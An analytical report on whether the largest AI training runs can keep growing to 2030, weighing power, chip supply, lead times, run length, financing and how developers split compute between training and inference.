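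The distance between data centres limits a training run less than the volume of data they have to exchange. If a fibre-optic loop 11,000 km long connected data centres across the United States, synchronising them would take about 0.11 seconds per update, which would allow 240 million updates in 300 days and a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. But each site also has to send an adjustment for every parameter at every update. With a single network switch of the best kind available in 2024, this would limit the largest run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI expected links in 2030 to have roughly 80 to 400 times that capacity, enough for 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

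### How much growth these limits allow

Epoch AI concluded that, given all four constraints, a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It judged power the most likely to limit growth first, followed by chips. *AI in 2030* reached a similar conclusion a year later, projecting growth of 4–5x a year and a largest run of about 10^29 FLOP.

These totals imply slower growth from today's level than the headline rates, because Grok 4 was already above the 4x trend line when it came out. From Grok 4's estimated compute, a developer would need to grow only 3.3x a year to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by July 2030, or 2.9x a year to reach 10^29. Growth at the 5x trend for language models would lead to 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP by the same date. That is nearly twice the median estimate for chips and close to the top of the range for power, so the 2024 study supports 5x growth much less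 strongly than 3x or 4x.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says chip production could support a training run with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030 (about 2 × 10^30 FLOP), while existing growth rates require only 10,000 times (about 2 × 10^29). This assessment draws on Epoch AI's study, so it isn't an independent estimate. The apparent tenfold margin also depends on which trend one uses. Elsewhere the report says that growth of 5x a year would make the largest runs about 3,000 times bigger than today's. Measured from Grok 4, that is 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP, close to the limit set by chip production. The report's summary also says compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits. On power, the report expects the largest runs of 2030 to need 4–16 GW and considers US construction plans likely to be enough for runs of about 10 GW.

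### Growth at the companies

Since 2024 the leading developers have expanded at close to the rate the argument requires. OpenAI had 0.2 GW of data-centre power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Its computing capacity grew faster because newer chips do more work per watt, and Epoch AI estimates that it rose 17-fold over the two years. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, its power capacity will have grown by 2.5x a year since 2025, a little slower than in the previous two years.

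Spending on compute is also growing quickly, at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI, according to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A dollar usually buys more computing power each year, so compute would normally grow faster than spending. This year has been an exception, at least for rented chips, whose hourly price had risen about 30% by May.

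The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has also grown quickly, doubling every seven months (3.3x a year) since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If growth continued at that pace from Colossus 2, the largest site would have about 6 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, well above the 3.7 million expected of Meta's Hyperion.

A company's total compute can grow faster than its largest training run, for example if serving users takes up the new chips. *AI in 2030* argues that heavy demand from users is a reason to train larger models, because developers can trade training compute for inference compute. A model trained with ten times as much compute needs roughly a tenth of the inference compute to do equally good work. A developer using 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could therefore get the same results by using 10 for each, a total of 20 instead of 101. This argument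 doesn't establish how much of the training compute goes to a single run, and it leaves out the share used for experiments.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, and they cannot do that indefinitely.

### A faster forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected faster near-term growth. It is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligent systems by the end of 2027. Dean expected the efficiency of AI chips to improve by 1.35x a year and their production to grow by 1.65x a year, limited mainly by packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Together these would multiply the world's AI compute by about 2.25 each year, taking it from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The leading company's share would also grow by about 1.5x a year,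 so its compute would grow by 3.4x a year.

Dean then multiplied the leading company's compute by the fraction going to its main training run. The first run in the scenario uses 10^27 FLOP and ends in May 2025. The next uses 4 × 10^27 and ends in February 2026, and a third uses 2 × 10^28 and ends in March 2027. After that the company trains no large new model from scratch. It adds 10^28 FLOP, mostly for post-training, by August 2027 and another 10^28 by December. The 2026 and March 2027 runs are each about three times as large as the 5x trend from Grok 4 would give.

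Later estimates allow a partial check:

| Quantity | Dean's forecast, April 2025 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold |
| Leading company's compute in 2025 | 1 million H100-equivalents on average | OpenAI grew from 0.4 to 1.7 million |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion (OpenAI, reported) |
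| Leading company's compute costs, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion (OpenAI, planned) |
| Leading company's power, end of 2027 | 10 GW | "Low double-digit" GW in 2027 (OpenAI's forecast) |
| Largest run completed by February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4, largest known) |

The forecasts of chips and money have held up very well. There is no similar evidence for the forecast of run sizes, although an undisclosed run could have reached 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Dean got that figure by assuming that the company would have 9% of 18 million H100-equivalents and use 40% of its share for one run over about eight months. Using 10% instead would give 10^27 FLOP, which is closer to the unofficial estimates for 2026 models. Dean called the section on how companies divide their compute a best guess, and considered the sections on production and distribution better informed.

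Even in this forecast, growth slows before 2030. Dean expected the supply of silicon wafers to limit chip production after 2027, cutting its growth from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year. With chip efficiency still improving 1.35x a year, the world's production of AI compute would then grow only 1.7x a year.

### Whether companies will pay

Epoch AI's 2024 study examined what growth was possible, but mostly not whether anyone would pay for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that uses the study's findings, points out that technical feasibility is not evidence that developers will spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. The safety report similarly expects growth to continue only "if investment is sustained".

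The cost is large but now conceivable. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so the 6 GW that Epoch AI's central case requires would cost around $230 billion at today's prices. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft together spent about that much on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). A developer could also use the site for several years and for many purposes besides one training run.

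In 2024 Epoch AI suggested that investors might be persuaded to spend this much if, for example, a model like GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute fell from 251% of its sales in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, because sales grew even faster than the compute bill. Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed to about 45% in the third quarter, but a year at that quarterly rate would still more than quadruple its revenue.

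Lenders have been willing to finance AI infrastructure ahead of revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for infrastructure that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, a separate company borrows $34.5 billion, buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term.

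Growth to 2030 needs this to continue at a much larger scale. If the two companies' revenue grew by 4x a year from August 2026, it would reach $6.7 trillion in August 2029, about a ninth of the $60 trillion that the world's workers earn in a year. If it grew by 2.5x a year, the rate at which the cost of frontier training runs has been rising, it would reach about $1.6 trillion. The slower path is easier to believe, but it still requires AI to do a meaningful share of the world's paid work within three years. Existing contracts guarantee much less growth. Anthropic expects to spend $518 billion on infrastructure over the next decade, about 80% of it under commitments it can't cancel, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026). That averages $52 billion a year, not far above the company's annual rate of $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

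Better models may not bring in enough money to justify their cost. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model improved about as much as expected from its extra compute. Timing is another risk, because developers have to order capacity long before they know what they will earn from it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* (2026) that Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought $1 trillion of compute for the end of 2027 and its revenue came to only $800 billion. Amodei expects extremely capable AI within a few years but buys less compute than that expectation would justify, because being wrong by a year could ruin the company.

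## The case that growth slows before 2030

Amodei's problem, having to order computing capacity long before knowing how much revenue it will bring in, gets worse as the orders grow. Edelman and Ho (2025), writing for Epoch AI, expect this alone to slow the growth of compute. Other forecasters expect a slowdown because training runs will stop getting longer, and still others doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic can keep taking a larger share of the world's AI chips.

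### Longer lead times

Hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cost nearly $10 billion. A thousandfold increase would cost around $10 trillion, and nobody knows how much revenue it would bring in. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to increase spending perhaps tenfold at a time, checking what the new models earn before paying for the next step.

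How long a step takes depends on its lead time, the time from the decision to add capacity until a developer can use it. Larger sums buy things that take longer to build:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
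| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Cloud providers rent out hundreds of chips, sometimes a thousand or more, at a few days' notice, enough for a training run of about 10^24 FLOP. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes longer. Meta waited six months for 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s. A chip maker upgrading a factory waits 12–18 months for equipment, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, and then has to install it and get it working reliably. A new factory takes about three years to build, and permits and preparation can add more.

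From the top of the table to the bottom, investment rises 10,000-fold and the lead time grows by four to five years. This is the basis for Edelman and Ho's rule that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

They applied the rule to OpenAI, which they thought had more than $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, with that value growing 2.2x a year. At that pace, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, it would get there around 2035, growing roughly 1.5x a year on average. Both rates are in dollars, so computing power would grow faster as chips get cheaper.

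The five-year delay is longer than the rule alone would produce. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps, so one extra year per step would move the date only to about 2032. Edelman and Ho get a later date because the delays in their projection accumulate from one step to the next. That makes much more sense if investors wait for the returns on one step before starting another.

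Edelman and Ho were unsure how large the effect is. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, though a project of that scale typically takes about two years. They thought lead times might grow by only four months per tenfold increase instead of eight, which would halve the effect. Eight months is already less than the year they use in their main projection. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money, and investors might be able to use better benchmarks to predict what a model will earn before it is deployed. Edelman and Ho were still confident about the direction of the effect. They added that the argument applies more directly to a developer's total compute than to its largest training run, which could keep growing at 5x a year for another year or two if training got a larger share of the chips.

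Events since then support Edelman and Ho's claim that lead times are long better than their claim that companies will wait before spending more. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned capital expenditure for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late. But OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute this year, from $16 billion to $50 billion, whereas Edelman and Ho expected its growth to slow from a 2.2x trend. One of their examples of a long lead time was Meta's Hyperion data centre, which they expected in late 2029 or 2030 and Epoch AI now expects by January 2028.

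The developers also haven't waited for returns before committing to more compute. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Anthropic's commitments total $900.9 billion, about half of which it expects to incur by the end of 2030, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Such large commitments shorten the delay between steps, because suppliers can start building before the previous generation of models has paid off. They also bring both companies to the bottom row of the table, where more compute may require new chip factories and starting one or two years early is no longer enough to cover the lead time.

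### How long a training run can usefully be

A developer can increase training compute without buying more chips by training for longer. Epoch AI looked at 38 language models that ranked in the top five by compute at release, and found that training time has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. But a developer that starts a long run today is largely committed to today's training methods, and often to today's chips. A competitor that starts later can use better methods and chips, and finish on the same day with a better model.

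Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when waiting wins. In their simplest case, a developer has a fixed budget and has to finish by a date T. It buys chips at an earlier date S and trains on them until T, so that:

compute per dollar = H(S) × (T − S)

Here H(S) is the computing speed that a dollar buys at date S. If H grows exponentially at a rate g per year, compute per dollar is highest when the run lasts:

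T − S = 1/g

With the 2022 estimate for chips, g is 0.281, so price-performance doubles every two and a half years. Starting a month late would shorten a five-year run by 1.7%, but the chips would deliver 2.3% more performance per dollar, so the developer should wait. The same delay would shorten a two-year run by 4.2% for the same gain, so the developer should start now. The two effects balance for a run of 1/0.281 years, or about 3.6 years.

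Progress in algorithms shortens this limit on run length a great deal. Better training methods produce a better model from the same number of operations, so their growth rate adds to that of the chips. Epoch AI's later estimates are 3x a year for algorithms and 1.35x for chips. As continuous rates these are ln 3 = 1.10 and ln 1.35 = 0.30, which total 1.40. The limit is therefore 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If runs keep getting 1.4x longer each year, they reach the limit in May 2027, though the interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029.

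A developer that expects a larger budget next year has another reason to wait. When Sevilla and colleagues included growing budgets in their model, along with an older, lower estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress, the best length for a training run fell to 6.5 months. However, a developer can start now and add chips during the run as money comes in. In May 2026 they added a version of the model that allows for this, which gives a best length of 10.2 months.

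A two-year run would still perform more operations than a nine-month run on the same chips, so none of these figures is a cap on FLOP. But the longer run would be a poor use of the chips, because the developer could get a better model by starting later.

Developers do not seem to choose the length of their runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a study from a 2023 mentorship programme at Epoch AI, compared the model with data on 95 training runs. The average run used a type of chip that was two and a half years old, so it got about half the compute per dollar it could have had. Longer runs consistently got more compute per dollar, even among the largest, so most developers could have gained by training for longer. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, told the study's author that hardware improves in jumps that are too hard to predict to plan around.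 The model also leaves out the value that chips still have when the run ends.

The limit held up better in the test than the reasoning behind it did. The longest run in the data lasted six months, which exceeded the strictest version of the limit (5.4 months at the time) but none of the others. In a reply, Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the disadvantages of a late release, but it still expected that no one would choose a run longer than about a year.

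If training runs stopped getting longer, training compute for language models would grow about 3.6x a year instead of 5x, unless developers added chips faster by building bigger clusters or spreading a run over several sites.

Runs may already have stopped getting longer. On the 1.4x trend, the largest runs should now last around seven months, but *AI in 2030* cited reports that they had settled at about two months. Grok 4's estimated 246 million H100-hours would have taken 51 days on the 200,000 chips of the first Colossus. If two months is typical, run length stopped contributing to growth some time ago, and 2027 has no special importance. Developers could also still get a one-time increase in compute of about fourfold by lengthening runs from two months to 8.6.

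### The leading developers' share of the world's chips

Developers can use more chips in place of longer training runs only if they can get the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably had more than a million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about five million, the most of any company, but about half of its AI compute went to its cloud business and part of the rest to products such as recommendation systems. Meta owned 2.3 million and divided them similarly. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers at all five companies together probably had less than half of the world's total.

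When a group of developers grows faster than the world's supply, its share rises as follows:

share after t years = starting share × (developers' growth ÷ world growth)^t

In Epoch AI's example, compute that starts at 20% of the world total grows 4x a year while the total grows 3x. Its share therefore increases by a third each year, to 27%, 36%, 47%, 63% and then 84%, and would reach 100% in the summer of 2031.

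On its own, this example allows 4x growth to last until 2030, but its inputs are generous. Sales of new computing power have been growing at only 2.5x a year, and the growth of the world's stock will approach that rate if this continues. The other three developers also want to grow. The table shows when developers growing at 4x a year would need every AI chip in the world. The last row uses 45% to illustrate "less than half".

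| Developers' share at the end of 2025 | World compute grows 3x a year | World compute grows 2.5x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (OpenAI and Anthropic, low estimate) | 2032 | Start of 2030 |
| 20% (OpenAI and Anthropic, high estimate) | 2031 | Mid-2029 |
| 45% (all five) | Late 2028 | Late 2027 |

Growth would have to slow well before these dates, because other buyers hold many of the chips under long contracts and will not give them up cheaply. Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in 2025, for all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. The deal also shows that a developer with strong sales can grow at the expense of a weaker one, so OpenAI and Anthropic might keep growing at 4x for a year or two after the five as a group have slowed down.

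The whole industry has had a similar one-off gain. Before ChatGPT, chip makers were already producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch much of that capacity to AI. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes a thousandfold increase in the world's AI compute since the start of 2022 partly to this spare capacity.

### What sustained growth would cost

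Once their share stops rising, the developers can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Estimates from Epoch AI put that at about 2.5x a year, with spending growing by 1.7x and price-performance by 1.49x. To hold 4x a year, spending would have to grow by 4 ÷ 1.49, or about 2.7x a year. If price-performance falls back to its longer-run growth of about 1.3x, the figure is 3.1x. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, the two rates of spending growth lead to very different places:

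| Year | Spending grows 1.7x a year (compute 2.5x) | Spending grows 2.7x a year (compute 4x) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.7 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
| 2029 | $2.9 trillion | $7.3 trillion |
| 2030 | $4.9 trillion | $20 trillion |

A trillion dollars is a little under 1% of the world's annual output. By 2030, the 4x path would take nearly a fifth of today's output, and even the 2.5x path would take 4% to 5%.

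Spending has grown faster than 1.7x this year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald puts their plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) puts the total with Oracle at about $800 billion and cites analysts' estimates of over $1 trillion for 2027. Bank of America expects up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, cites an industry forecast of $1.3 trillion. These forecasts imply that spending will grow by about 1.3x to 1.8x in 2027, depending on which companies each one covers. If price-performance keeps improving at its recent rate, new compute would grow by 1.9x to 2.7x.

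Cash is the more immediate difficulty. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle doubled their capital expenditure to $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026). Their businesses generated a record $542.9 billion in cash, 29% more than a year earlier, but for the first time since at least 2011 this did not cover the investment. They had already cut share buybacks by 83%, so they can't free up much more cash that way.

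Suppose the cash the five companies generate grows by another 29%, to $700 billion in the first nine months of 2027. If their capital expenditure grows by 1.7x, they will be about $250 billion short. They could plausibly borrow that much, since they issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. If capital expenditure grows by 2.7x, they will be about $800 billion short. 王 reports that the rating agency S&P expects six large AI investors (these five and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) to spend more cash than they generate in both 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029.

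The companies' AI sales are growing quickly, but more slowly than their spending. In the third quarter, revenue rose by 39% at Amazon's cloud business, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 103% at Google Cloud. Their combined revenue grew by about 56%, while the big four's capital expenditure grew by 84%.

Much of this new capacity is for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose revenue is still small compared with its cost. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, and Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October. Together, that is about an eighth of the capital expenditure that analysts expect in 2027. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October alone, while OpenAI's has barely changed in two months and is nearly 20% below the company's internal target. Hindustan Times attributes that shortfall largely to a weak reception for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model. At October's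 pace, the two companies' combined revenue would grow by about 2.6x in a year, close to what 4x growth in compute requires. But one month is weak evidence, and essentially all of that month's growth came from Anthropic.

Both companies can outspend their revenue for a while. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of the third quarter. If its spending on compute grew by 2.7x a year from $50 billion, it would pay $135 billion in 2027 and $365 billion in 2028. Its cash and a year's revenue at the present rate would cover the 2027 bill without new funding. The remainder and another year's revenue would cover only about a quarter of the 2028 bill, before salaries and other costs. By 2028, OpenAI would need several times its present revenue or hundreds of billions of dollars more from investors.

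OpenAI's contracts suggest slower growth. If the whole $750 billion is spent from 2027 to 2030, spending would grow about 1.6x a year from this year's $50 billion, and compute about 2.4x a year. Anthropic's commitments to the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year. If its spending grew 2.7x a year from the third quarter's annual rate of $40 billion, it would pass that average within about a year. Both companies can sign more contracts, so these figures are closer to a minimum than a forecast.

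*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) estimates how much growth would slow if spending on the largest AI training systems stopped rising. Between the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026, computing speed rose about 160-fold, or 3.55x a year, while the cost rose 2.35x a year to $22–28 billion. On the same path, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the first borderline plausible and the second very unlikely unless AI had become far more capable by then. If spending stayed flat, computing speed would grow only as fast as price-performance, at about 1.4x a year, and the 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years to repeat.

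Readers of the essay replied that chip designers' profit margins would shrink once demand stopped growing so fast, which would make compute cheaper. Nesov agreed but calculated that removing all the avoidable margin would save less than three of the 22 years. Another reply estimated that chip production and chip efficiency together would still grow by 1.56x a year, which would shorten the 22 years to about 17. The $140 billion figure looks less extreme than it did in 2025, since it is about a fifth of what the four largest spenders are investing this year. The $770 billion system would still cost slightly more than the four are investing in total.

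Even after a slowdown of this kind, the largest training runs in 2030 could be very large. Suppose the largest run grows at 5x a year from Grok 4 until the end of 2027, and then at the industry's 2.5x. By July 2030 it would reach about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. That is less than a fifth of what the 5x trend gives, but more than the 2 × 10^29 that Epoch AI judged feasible in its 2024 study. If growth instead fell to 1.4x at the end of 2027, the largest run would be about 6 × 10^28 FLOP. Much of the apparent disagreement about 2030 is therefore about whether 5x growth can last, and a forecaster who thinks it can't could still accept Epoch AI's figure.

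### Whether revenue or automation could raise the limit

Analysts have repeatedly underestimated AI spending. According to Mint, they have raised their forecasts of the five large companies' capital expenditure in fiscal year 2027 by an average of 183%, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade. At least one company, SpaceX, plans to increase its investment faster than the 4x path requires. Its investment would grow 3.2x, from $88.1 billion this year to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Anthropic has told investors that it doesn't have enough compute to meet demand for its models, so more chips would probably bring in more revenue.

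A few more years of such growth would require AI to change the economy. If AI systems could do a large part of the world's work, even $20 trillion a year might be a sensible investment. GATE, an economic model of automation, implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI today, though Edelman and Ho call this prediction dubious, and actual investment is far lower. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's core plan as a narrower kind of automation, using AI to improve AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

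Lead times make it hard for either kind of automation to keep compute growing at 4x a year up to 2030. A developer has to order a chip by about 2028 to have it running in 2030, and a chip maker has to start any new factory even earlier. Revenue from widespread automation would have to appear within the next two years, or lenders would have to advance trillions of dollars in expectation of it. Robots might eventually speed up construction, and AI might design projects that are quicker to build, but Edelman and Ho regard both possibilities as very speculative.

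Automated research could also shorten training runs. If it doubled the pace of algorithmic progress from 3x to 6x a year, methods would go out of date sooner, and the best length for a training run would fall from 8.6 months to 5.7. Each run would then use about a third less compute on the same number of chips, even though models would be improving faster.

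## The case that the largest training run is the wrong thing to forecast

A good forecast of a developer's total compute can be a poor forecast of its largest training run, because the developer can change how long its runs last or how it divides its chips between training and other work. A developer that bought more chips but shortened its runs, for example, might not train a larger model. In 2025, OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled, but its new flagship model, GPT-5, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier.

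The largest run depends on total compute and on three shares, one of which is the share that goes to research and development (R&D):

largest run = total compute × R&D share × final training runs' share of R&D × largest run's share of final training runs

A final training run is one that produces a released model, and it includes post-training. If total compute grows 4x in a year and the product of the three shares halves, the largest run only doubles.

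### How developers divide their compute

Pretraining occupies a large block of closely connected chips for weeks or months. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better attempts. Generating the attempts takes most of the chip time. Experiments include generating synthetic data, comparing methods in small training runs, and training models that the developer never releases. Inference, which serves users, competes with all of these for chips but brings in the revenue that pays for them.

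Developers experiment heavily because a failed pretraining run is expensive. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says he wants to be sure the algorithm is right before committing to the large run.

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, using figures that the company had shown to investors. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference and about $5 billion on R&D. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from spring 2024 to spring 2025. The largest run was for GPT-4.5, which probably trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give a cost of roughly $400 million. All the final runs together cost a little under $500 million, about a tenth of the spending on R&D compute.

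The R&D total is uncertain. OpenAI's accounts spread the cost of some research compute over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two. If the true figure is four, R&D compute came to $7 billion and final runs made up about 7% of it.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with the estimated cost of training the models they had released:

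| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu thought companies behind the frontier might spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy methods others have already tested. MiniMax's share fits that idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's share could be as low as 12.2% excluding its Hailuo video models, whose training compute is poorly known.

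These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a higher share of FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while developers wait between runs or fix failed ones. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, final runs that took a tenth of the spending would account for 18% of the FLOP.

The split between R&D and inference also changes from year to year. OpenAI's total compute spending rose 2.4x between 2024 and 2025, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Its R&D compute rose only about 1.6x, to around $8 billion, because inference took a growing share. Anthropic moved the other way. Tom's Hardware calculated from the company's IPO filing that serving customers took at most 44% of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026, when at least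 $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use. A forecaster who assumed a constant R&D share would have overestimated OpenAI's R&D compute and underestimated Anthropic's.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had previously trained each numbered generation of GPT with around 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5 broke this pattern because OpenAI had found a way to improve its models that took less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

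Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. For a model with 100 units of pretraining and 1 unit of post-training, tripling the pretraining adds 200 units, while tripling the post-training adds only 2. Around September 2024, researchers developed techniques for "reasoning models" that made those 2 extra units at least as useful as the 200. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using these techniques could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training matches an older one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

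OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But each experiment would have taken more time and compute, because a larger model needs more of both to generate each attempt at a task. OpenAI also needed a large supply of suitable tasks, which take time to design. Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at coding, and many people had been expecting a "GPT-5" since late 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. Developing GPT-5 probably still took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

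A shortage of chips also made a larger run less attractive. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more, occupying about half of the company's chips for three months. Since inference may have taken another 44%, OpenAI would have had almost nothing left for experiments. Josh You thought such a run "would be pretty irresponsible".

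OpenAI wasn't alone in this. By Epoch AI's count, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 5x a year would have multiplied compute by 56. The developers that did train much larger models gained no clear lead. Meta never released Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model, and Transformer notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. In those years, the largest run was a poor guide to which developer had the best model.

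### The return of larger runs

Post-training could not keep producing gains for so little compute, because those gains depended on starting from a small base. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that began at 1% of pretraining compute would match pretraining in eight months. Tripling it again would double the total training budget, and a larger pretraining run might be a better use of the money. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to return to its earlier trend, and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5, unless developers ran short of data or of tasks for reinforcement learning.

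OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but the largest training run in Epoch AI's public records is still Grok 4's, so there is no official confirmation that the trend has resumed. The chip shortage has eased, since 200,000 chips would have been 40% of OpenAI's supply at the start of 2025 but only about 11% by the end of the year.

The main evidence for a return to larger pretraining runs is unofficial. One analyst puts the largest runs behind 2026 models at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and suggests that Anthropic's Mythos 5 probably came from one of them. If the analyst is right, larger runs returned sooner than You expected, as he had forecast no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. The same analyst expects about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for 2028 models, which implies growth of 3.9x a year. That total is about a third of what the 5x-a-year trend from Grok 4 gives for mid-2028.

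One analyst inferred these figures from chips and power, and no developer has confirmed them. For 2026, the analyst assumes a developer used 300 MW of computing equipment, enough for 200,000 H100s, for three months at 40% utilisation. The analyst also assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as 16-bit. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same run would use about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, not much more than Grok 4 used. For 2028, the analyst assumes 3 GW of newer Nvidia chips.

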